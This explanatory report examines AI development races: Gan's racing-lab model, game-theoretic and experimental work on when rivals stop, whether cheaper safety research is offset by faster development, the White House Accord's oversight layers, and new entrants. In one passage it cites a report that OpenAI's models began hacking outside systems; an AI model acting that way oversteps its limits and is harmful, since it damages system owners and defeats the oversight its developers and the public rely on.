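In the main example there are three labs, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A one-year lead over two level rivals would raise a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to 55 percent. One month of delay costs a lab 0.25 percent of its stake in waiting and 2.5 percent in lost chances of the prize, or 2.75 percent altogether. Since it counts only a third of the hazard reduction, it needs three times as much:

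| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Racing hurdle | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3 |

The racing lab's hurdle adds up to 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds up. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent, so a racing lab demands 33 times as much safety from each month of delay. More labs would raise the racing hurdle further.

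| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of κ to match. Nobody has measured κ. The contest makes up most of the hurdle because discounting and the externality together supply only 0.75 percent, which is too little to explain why labs would race so fast despite such danger.

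How much of the added risk comes from the contest and how much from the externality also depends on which is removed first. Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

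When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough to make labs race this hard without any contest. AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed. So if developers believe AI is less dangerous, the contest is less necessary to explain why they hurry.

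Gan's common rule is best for the labs, but not necessarily for society. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would strengthen the case for slowing down, and what customers would lose by waiting years longer for better AI, which would weaken it.

In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them. Both causes would disappear, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too, so full openness is more a benchmark than a proposal. Publishing safety findings doesn't have the same effect, because labs can still compete on capability. When safety research becomes more productive, Gan's racing labs speed up, which cancels part of the safety gain.

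### How far rivals go before they stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Racing to Ruin* why firms that would all prefer to stop might keep going.

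Two firms advance a technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. It also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. A firm therefore compares the current risk of disaster with how fast its profit would grow if it continued.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier (the more advanced firm's technology) goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would take it if it assumed its rival would stop advancing. That assumption is too optimistic while the rival is still advancing and eroding the firm's profits, so a firm that would stop even under that assumption has no reason to continue. It also knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too.

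The gap between racing and restraint can still be large. In one of the paper's examples, progress raises the value of the market to a firm at a rate of 30 percent per unit of time. When the firms are level, taking market share from the rival adds another 50 percent. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20 percent and keeps rising. If progress didn't affect market shares, both firms would stop when that rate reached 30 percent, and the paper's formulas imply a 22 percent chance of a disaster before then. With market share at stake, they can go on until the rate reaches 80 percent, which raises the chance of a disaster to 78 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result requires both an externality, because each firm ignores its rival's losses from a disaster, and a contest, because each firm counts the customers it takes from its rival as a gain.

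A delay in seeing a rival stop can push the frontier further. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the disaster could still happen in the meantime. Each firm would rather stop second, so both hold out. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If the delay is short, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot the upper limit roughly in proportion to the average delay.

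In a simple version of the model, racing forever could sustain itself only if news that a rival had stopped took more than 15 units of time to arrive. That is a very long delay, since firms that kept racing would face disaster after one unit on average. Distrust is a bigger problem. If each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, too little trust makes both race forever in every equilibrium. When news takes two units on average to arrive, the threshold works out to about a 9 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop. That requires little trust, but the example also assumes that continued racing is certain to end in disaster.

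When firms have limited trust in each other, finding out sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help. A firm that stops first loses less, because a willing rival will respond sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Better monitoring can therefore make it harder for firms to stop together before it eventually makes it safe for one to stop first.

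### An experiment on racing

People might not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play competing technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps and always paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

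The player who took the risk bore all the harm, so players competed without an externality. They still had a strong reason to take a small risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. A player who switched to Unsafe for one round would win outright with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and would expect to earn about 99 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect to earn about 7.

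After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict Unsafe choices either. The 10 percent group came later and had a different mix of nationalities, so its higher figure is weaker evidence that risk matters.

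The best predictor of a player's move was the other player's previous move. In the full statistical models, when a player had just played Safe and was in an average position, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent. This could reflect a reluctance to fall behind, retaliation, or both.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was one step further ahead had about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). It did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. And because losers faced no setback, a player who was sure to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe,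 unlike a developer whose system could cause a disaster even if it was behind in the race.

The experiment is some evidence that competition can lead people to make risky choices even when they bear all of the risk themselves. It is weak evidence about how strongly AI companies respond to competition, since they have far more at stake and their decisions pass through boards, lawyers and staff.

### What can restrain a race

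Caution could be profitable because it protects a developer's reputation. The teams in Armstrong's model sell nothing until the race is over, but real developers sell products throughout it and can lose customers after a bad failure. Trout pointed out, though, that concern for reputation gives developers much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe.

Liability could make a developer count more of the harm it risks. The row of Gan's results without the externality gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If each lab counted all the hazard its research imposes on the others, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent, even though the contest continued. Liability could achieve this only if courts could make companies pay for a risk before anything had gone wrong, or if companies expected to be able to pay afterwards, and a catastrophe large enough to destroy the industry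 might leave no company to sue.

Fear of disaster can also restrain developers without any outside pressure. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research has made safe, and the danger grows as it moves beyond that. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be ahead of safety:

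- If the danger is low, both firms race.
- If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing is.

The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses, which is another argument for liability. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms that wait for it don't have to wait as long. But firms could still race even if safety advanced almost as fast as they could develop AI, so a government can't count on research grants alone to end a race.

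*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, whether this happens depends on how harmful losing control would be, the winner's advantage and the gap between the rivals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that even a state that is behind will hold back a risky technology until it catches up, if the state isn't very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile.

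This restraint depends on developers recognising the danger and seeing what their rivals do. Two firms could both be in serious danger and still race because one of them thinks the risk is small. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

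In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies soon supported the call. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It does not limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan argues that it therefore leaves the incentive to race in place. A pledge by one lab would also achieve little. If one of Gan's three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from all three slowing down together.

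## When safety becomes cheaper, do racing developers become safer or faster?

A grant for safety research makes safety cheaper but does not change the prize for finishing first. A developer in a race can use the savings to build a safer system or to build a more capable one sooner. The second response, called offsetting, cancels part of the safety gain. It is the main theoretical objection to research grants as a remedy for underinvestment.

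Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a worst-case scenario. In it, researchers discover how to align many AI systems at little cost and tell every company and government. Some years later, AI is as risky as before because companies have used the discovery to take bigger risks. Drivers with seatbelts and cyclists with helmets may also take more risks, but this usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. Modeling Cooperation expects the effect to be stronger in AI because companies take risks to beat their rivals.

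### The model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

- **p** is performance, and **Xp** is the computing power a developer spends on it.
- **s** is safety, measured as odds, and **Xs** is the computing power spent on it. The chance that the developer causes no disaster is s/(1 + s), so s = 1 means 50 percent and s = 4 means 80 percent.
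- **α** and **β** determine how fast safety and performance grow with computing power. At 0.5, four times the computing power gives twice the result.
- **θ** (theta) is the strength of the safety-performance tradeoff. At 0, performance has no effect on safety. At 1, doubling performance halves s.
- **A** and **B** are productivity. If A doubles, the same computing power gives twice the safety.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A disaster destroys the prize and may cause each developer further losses. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

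Public safety research can be treated as a rise in A. Suppose a developer starts at s = 1, and a published method doubles A. If the developer changes nothing else, its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. But if θ is 1 and β is 0.5, it could instead use four times as much computing power on performance. Performance would double, but s would fall back to 1 and the risk of disaster would return to 50 percent.

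Whether it would go that far depends on its incentives. Jensen and colleagues vary the price of computing power and developers' beliefs about A, but not A itself. The table below uses their equations to calculate the effect of doubling A. It assumes two identical developers, α and β both equal to 0.5, and no loss from a disaster except the prize. In every row, each developer starts with s = 2, so the chance that neither causes a disaster is initially 44 percent. Doubling A would raise it to 64 percent if they did not change their behaviour.

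| Strength of tradeoff (θ) | Increase in performance spending | Chance of no disaster | Share of safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 62% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% | 21% |
| 1 | 82% | 55% | 44% |
| 1.25 | 104% | 51% | 64% |

Developers spend more on performance in every row, because a prize that is more likely to survive is worth more effort. When θ is 0, the extra spending does no harm, and the small loss comes from a cut in safety spending. When θ is 1, a developer would have to quadruple its performance spending to cancel the gain, but it raises that spending by only 82 percent because extra risk also threatens its own prize.

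Developers could also be wrong about A. If θ is 1 and both developers believe that a new method has doubled A when it has had no effect, they speed up, and the chance of no disaster falls from 44 to 35 percent. A grant that produced a method that only seemed to work would therefore make disaster more likely. This is a good reason to fund people who test safety methods as well as people who invent them.

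Nobody knows what θ is for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest it is low, or even negative, where customers insist on safety, as they do with self-driving cars. They also cite evidence that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow. This is mildly reassuring about everyday behaviour but weak evidence about systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

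### Subsidising computing power instead

A government might give developers cheap computing power in the hope that they will spend some of it on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that, with identical developers, a higher price of computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β

If a developer multiplies all its spending by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α and β both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling all spending cuts safety by about 16 percent, so cheap computing power would do harm. At θ = 0.5, doubling raises safety by about 19 percent. The model is too complicated to solve with algebra, so Jensen and colleagues checked this and their other claims by computer at many parameter values. They describe the results as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs.

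They also consider a subsidy to just one developer. A very large one improves safety, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the developer cares only about winning. If it also values performance for its own sake, it has a reason to keep pursuing performance. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety unless the tradeoff between safety and performance is weak.

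When the tradeoff is strong, subsidising the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than subsidising the weaker one, because a larger lead takes some pressure off the leader. In the paper's example, though, subsidising neither is safest once the tradeoff is strong enough.

Subsidising the most cautious developer can backfire too. If caution means thinking that a disaster would be more harmful, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious developer, because a cautious developer that falls behind will sacrifice less safety to catch up than a reckless one would. If caution means believing that safety is hard to achieve, subsidising the cautious developer is better when the difference in beliefs is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster.

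Openly published research avoids most of these problems, since every developer can use it. But a grant to one company that keeps the results secret is a subsidy to that company, and probably a small one by industry standards.

### Can offsetting cancel a whole breakthrough?

Jensen and colleagues take the idea of a safety-performance tradeoff from a 2021 paper by Trager and others, *Strategic Implications of AI Safety Research*. Trager, Bova and colleagues later worked with Modeling Cooperation to turn the idea into an interactive tool, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022). The model starts from the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough lets the company increase either safety or performance without reducing the other, but in this model competition can erase the whole benefit.

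Cheaper safety reduces risk if companies are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies at that point have nothing to gain by giving up safety. As alignment becomes cheaper, total safety may therefore stay flat at first and start to rise only when companies reach the boundary. This means a large discovery might improve safety a lot even if a small one would not improve it at all.

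Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are probably already going as fast as they can. Somewhat cautious companies have been holding back, and a small improvement in safety gives them a reason to speed up.

In this model, a safety improvement can even increase total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and the winner is determined in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research helps developers build more capable systems, which would move the boundary and cause some offsetting even there.

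The two models give different results on full offsetting mainly because they use different assumptions about how developers trade safety for performance and how that affects their chances of winning. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, which summarises related work by some of the same researchers, warns readers not to change their views too much based on any one model, including its own.

AI developers probably fall between the two cases. The chip supply limits how fast they can go in any given year, but they can still speed up by moving computing power away from customers or shortening the testing before a release.

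### More productive safety research in Gan's race

Gan tested offsetting in the model of three racing labs, where a month of delay is worth taking only if it lowers the danger by enough. The test raises the amount of safety knowledge each lab gains per month:

| Safety learned per month | Risk at an unchanged pace | Computing power for capability research | Risk after labs speed up | Share of safety gain lost |
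|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 25% more | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% more | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as much | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

When labs learn faster, less danger remains, so an extra month of delay removes less of it and they are less willing to wait. In the last row, they reach the limit of what they can put into capability research, which is 95 percent of their computing power because safety takes the other 5 percent. This limit keeps the loss below a third, even though safety research is twice as productive.

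A safety finding published by a public laboratory before the race began would have a similar effect. If it cut the danger by a tenth at every level of capability, it would also cut the value of each month of delay by a tenth. The rewards for speed would not change, so labs would go faster until a month of delay was worth taking again.

Labs that coordinate also speed up in Gan's model. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, labs under a common rule raise their capability research from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of computing power, but risk still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. Giving up some of the safety gain for speed is therefore sensible, since society also benefits from having better AI sooner, but it becomes a problem when developers are risking other people's lives.

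Forcing labs to do more safety research also has limited effects. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, the racing labs put the other 75 percent into capability research. Risk falls only to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also set their pace. One reason is that extra computing power has diminishing returns, so labs learn only about 62 percent faster.

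Gan probably overstates how far labs would speed up in this case. The labs in the model give customers no computing power at all, and they lose nothing by doing so because the model leaves out revenue from customers. A real company would find it hard to stop serving its customers, even during a race.

The closest thing to a measurement is the online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Players chose unsafe development only 8 percentage points more often when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent than when it was 60 percent. By a rough calculation, the average risk fell from about 34 percent to 6.4 percent and would have fallen to 5.6 percent if behaviour had not changed, so the increase in unsafe choices offset only about 3 percent of the safety gain. But the two groups were not fully comparable, and the stakes were tiny.

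### A published method still has to be used

All of these calculations assume that developers adopt the better method, but they may not, because even a free method usually has an alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of using the safe system. For example, a grant can pay for discovering a way to monitor AI agents, but the developer still pays for the computing power to run the monitor and loses customers if it slows the product.

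In the earlier example, a month of testing cost a racing developer 25, including 20 in lost customers, and would have spared it only 10 in harm. If a grant pays for a way to finish the same tests in two weeks, the cost falls to about 12.5 and the developer still skips them. If the alignment tax is halved again, so that the tests take one week, the cost falls to about 6 and the developer runs them, which prevents harm worth 50.

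Here the developer slows down when safety becomes cheaper, which is the opposite of offsetting. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of research. A method that reaches the same safety in less time, or works equally well on more capable systems, lets a developer give up less to be careful. In Jensen's model, that is closer to lowering θ than to raising A. Funders should prefer such projects where they can identify them, because developers lose less by adopting the results.

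Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a company will accept a safety measure, but may not be most of the explanation. It also describes the reverse of offsetting, in which a rushed but reasonable developer may respond to progress in capabilities by giving up more usefulness for safety, since it has more to spare.

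A company can also have the knowledge and not act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More published research would not have solved that problem, because the company already had the warnings.

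### What binding rules add

A rule that binds every developer can make them all pay the alignment tax, so none of them loses customers to a rival that avoids it. Its effect on offsetting depends on what it limits. This table returns to Jensen's model with θ = 1, where a breakthrough doubles A and the chance of no disaster starts at 44 percent:

| Rule for both developers | Chance of no disaster after the breakthrough |
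|---|---|
| No rule | 55% |
| Safety spending may not fall | 56% |
| Performance may not rise | 62% |
| Neither may change | 64% |

Preventing developers from cutting safety spending makes hardly any difference, because the safety gain is offset mostly by extra performance. Limiting performance preserves nearly all of the gain, but it also delays any benefits from better systems.

Suppose instead that the law sets a minimum safety standard, requiring each developer to reach s = 4, an 80 percent chance of causing no disaster. If A then doubles, both developers can double their performance and still comply without spending more on safety, which leaves the risk unchanged. A government that relied on such a standard would have to tighten it as research made safety cheaper, or the public would be paying for faster AI.

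Gan's results also suggest that slowing the labs can reduce risk almost as much as doubling the productivity of safety research while the race continues. If a common rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best such rule would reduce risk from 75 to 47 percent. The two policies are complements, because a delay gives researchers more time and higher productivity lets them accomplish more in that time.

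Such a rule would be hard to enforce because a lab that secretly sped up would still improve its chances of winning. Rivals that agree to restrict development may also violate competition law. Gan thinks safety and pacing standards can be distinguished from agreements on prices or output, but does not show that an exemption for them would be harmless.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

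President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
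2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the repairs.

The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

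This could narrow the gap between publication and use. An auditor can ask why a company has not adopted a method that its rivals already use, and the companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If public research produced a good way to monitor agents, those meetings would be an obvious place for six of the most important companies to agree to adopt it together.

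But the accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Mascellino notes that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. The companies do not have to publish the audit results, and they remain free to choose how much to spend on safety and how fast to develop AI. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Gan points out that this would make the controls binding but still let each company decide how fast to develop AI.

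### When would developers cancel the whole gain?

Developers are most likely to fully offset a safety improvement when they are holding back because they fear a disaster, can easily turn extra safety into performance, and expect a small lead to win the race. Faster development could then cancel out a modest improvement that everyone knows about. Developers who overestimate the improvement could end up taking more risk than before.

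Developers are much less likely to cancel out a safety improvement by going faster when something else limits their speed, such as a shortage of chips or a rule that binds all of them. The improvement may also be too large for extra speed to cancel, as with the bigger breakthroughs in the model by Trager and colleagues. Some safety work can't be exchanged for performance at all. A better way to detect AI-written fraud, for example, would do little to help a developer train its next model.

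The effect also depends on who suffers the harm. A safety improvement can lead a developer to speed up only if the risk was slowing it down. If the developer ignored a harm because it fell on others, a cheaper way to prevent that harm gives it no new reason to speed up, but it may not use the method either. Grants for preventing such harms therefore need liability or regulation to encourage adoption, but faster development should offset little of the safety gained.

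Catastrophic risks are a harder case, because a catastrophe would also destroy what the developers hope to win. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would prefer a slower pace if their rivals slowed down too, so the danger matters to them. Cheaper safety could weaken that restraint. But the racing labs in Gan's model also stand to lose everything in a catastrophe, and they keep at least about two-thirds of the safety gain in every case where research becomes more productive.

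## What do new entrants gain, and does easier entry reduce or raise risk?

Most models of offsetting assume a fixed set of developers, but published safety research also reaches companies that enter later. A newcomer that starts with good methods is safer than one that starts without them. However, free methods may also make entry cheaper, and more developers could mean a faster race and more systems that can fail.

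### How a free method helps a small company

The upfront cost of safety research weighs most on a small company, which has few customers to spread it over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs $20 million to develop and $1 million a year to run:

| | Large incumbent | New entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 million | 1 million |
| Cost of developing the tests, per customer | $0.20 | $20 |
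| Cost of running them, per customer per year | $0.01 | $1 |

The entrant would struggle to recover $20 from each customer when its rival needs only 20 cents, so it will probably go without the tests. If a public laboratory develops and publishes them, the entrant pays only $1 per customer a year. It can then test its first model and fix problems before anyone relies on the product. An incumbent that had not yet developed its own tests would also save $20 million, but only 20 cents per customer, so publication narrows the incumbent's cost advantage.

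The entrant still needs people who understand the tests. In a 1990 article, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to see the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. A firm builds this ability largely by doing related research itself. Its research therefore produces findings and also helps it use other people's, which gives it some reason to keep doing research even when it could copy.

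A newcomer with no safety researchers may not notice that a published test is out of date, or that a method that worked on another company's model doesn't work on the newcomer's model. It would need to hire a few specialists as well as pay the $1 million. If nobody in the company can judge the results, passing the tests could give it false confidence.

### Who uses the public tools?

The best-documented public tool is Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute released in May 2024. It lets researchers set up repeatable tests of AI models, score them and compare the results. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, serious testing also requires a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to model providers, and computing power to host models. Every team builds much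 of this from scratch, so the institute has now published its own methods and some of its infrastructure. This reduces the skill a newcomer needs, though someone still has to run the systems.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too. Public research clearly saved these organisations a fixed cost, but they test AI models rather than develop them. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) says that companies also use the institute's tools, but doesn't name any.

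Thinking Machines Lab, a newcomer that started in 2025, recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which anyone can download and modify. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's training service. The research directions it suggests draw heavily on published safety work, including Anthropic's research on filtering dangerous information out of training data, so the company clearly has people who can absorb such research. The announcement does not say that the company used these methods on its own models, which makes it weaker evidence of adoption. It does show that an entrant can add to published safety research as well as draw on it.

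The announcement also suggests that entrants' needs depend on whether they release their models' weights. Further training by someone else may remove the safeguards that a developer trained into a model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it, but a company that releases the weights gives up most of that control. Better monitoring of users' requests would therefore help an entrant with open weights less than filtering training data or building safeguards that resist tampering. A government that wants its research to help newcomers should check whether they are likely to release their weights.

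### How safe are newer companies?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the broadest comparison, with outside experts grading nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023, failed. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

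The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), found the same three companies clearly ahead of the rest. Each got a C+ for its safety framework, the document that sets out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities, while no other company got more than a D+. On preparation for existential risks, the three leaders each got a D and the other companies failed.

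The gap may be smaller than these grades suggest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the summer grades are based largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey. Four companies did not answer the survey, including all three that received failing grades. A company that takes precautions but says little about them would get a poor grade. The index measures what companies do about safety, not how likely their systems are to cause harm.

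A company's age doesn't explain the ranking by itself. Anthropic was a new entrant in 2021 and now ranks first, while Meta, a much older company, ranks below all three leaders. Still, several newcomers remain well behind despite having had years of published safety research to draw on, probably because some lack the skill to use it and others lack a reason to.

### Why newcomers may need less safety to compete

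A safety failure at a large company attracts more attention than one at a small company, and some rules apply only to developers that use a great deal of computing power. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how these differences affect competition between an established company and a newcomer. Each company trains a model, and for each piece of training data it can use either the answer that is best for performance or the one that is best for safety. The established company has to keep its safety violations below a strict limit to protect its reputation, while the newcomer has a looser limit. Customers choose whichever model performs better.

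The safety answers pull the incumbent's model away from its best possible performance. Even with unlimited data, it is left with a performance loss, G. A newcomer with no safety limit can train for performance alone, and its error shrinks with its amount of data, N, roughly as N^(−ν). It catches up when the two are equal, which happens at about

N = G^(−1/ν)

Here ν measures how quickly a model improves with more data, and Jagadeesan and colleagues take its value, 0.34, from earlier research on language models. If stricter safety demands on the incumbent double its performance loss, the newcomer needs only about an eighth as much data to catch up. A newcomer can therefore overtake an incumbent that has unlimited data by being less safe.

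If the newcomer has a safety limit too, how much data it needs depends on the difference between the two companies' performance losses. If that difference halves, the newcomer needs about eight times as much data, or about 15 times as much when the limits are already close. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that when regulators scrutinize dominant companies more, they encourage competition but let in companies that win by being less safe.

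In the model, the newcomer's advantage comes entirely from the performance that the incumbent gives up for safety. Research that brought safety and performance closer together would shrink that advantage. If it halved G, a newcomer that ignored safety would need about eight times as much data to compete. Grants for research that reduces the alignment tax can therefore make entry harder for the companies that a government would least like to see enter.

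The exact multiples shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the paper models AI systems as linear regressions, which are far simpler than language models, and assumes that all customers want the same thing. Jagadeesan and colleagues also ask only whether a newcomer can enter, not whether it survives. But the main mechanism doesn't depend on these details. If customers reward performance and only incumbents have to be safe, newcomers have an advantage.

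### More developers and a faster race

Having more developers could change how every developer behaves, as well as adding some who are less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to disaster but delays its arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

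In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the race is so dangerous that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm would still suffer from a rival's disaster if it dropped out, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

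Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the market has fewer firms than the critical size, it can also make AGI safer because firms use some of the extra resources for safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous.

A free safety method is partly like extra money, since a developer that no longer has to pay for its own research can spend the savings on something else. By that reasoning, the savings would do some good in a concentrated market and some harm in a crowded one. But a published method also makes systems safer directly, which extra money does not.

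Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a public AI project that put safety ahead of speed could make the race safer, by offering a safer route to AGI and leading private firms to be more careful. This improves welfare only in some versions of the model, and a project able to compete at the frontier would cost far more than research grants. Still, the result shows that risk depends on how cautious developers are as well as how many there are.

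Gan puts numbers on the effect of adding labs, using the model in which a month of delay is worth taking only if it lowers the danger by more than the racing hurdle:

| Labs | Racing hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

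The 75 percent figure is again an assumption. Four labs reach the limit on capability research, so adding a fifth changes nothing. The change from two labs to three in the table is more informative.

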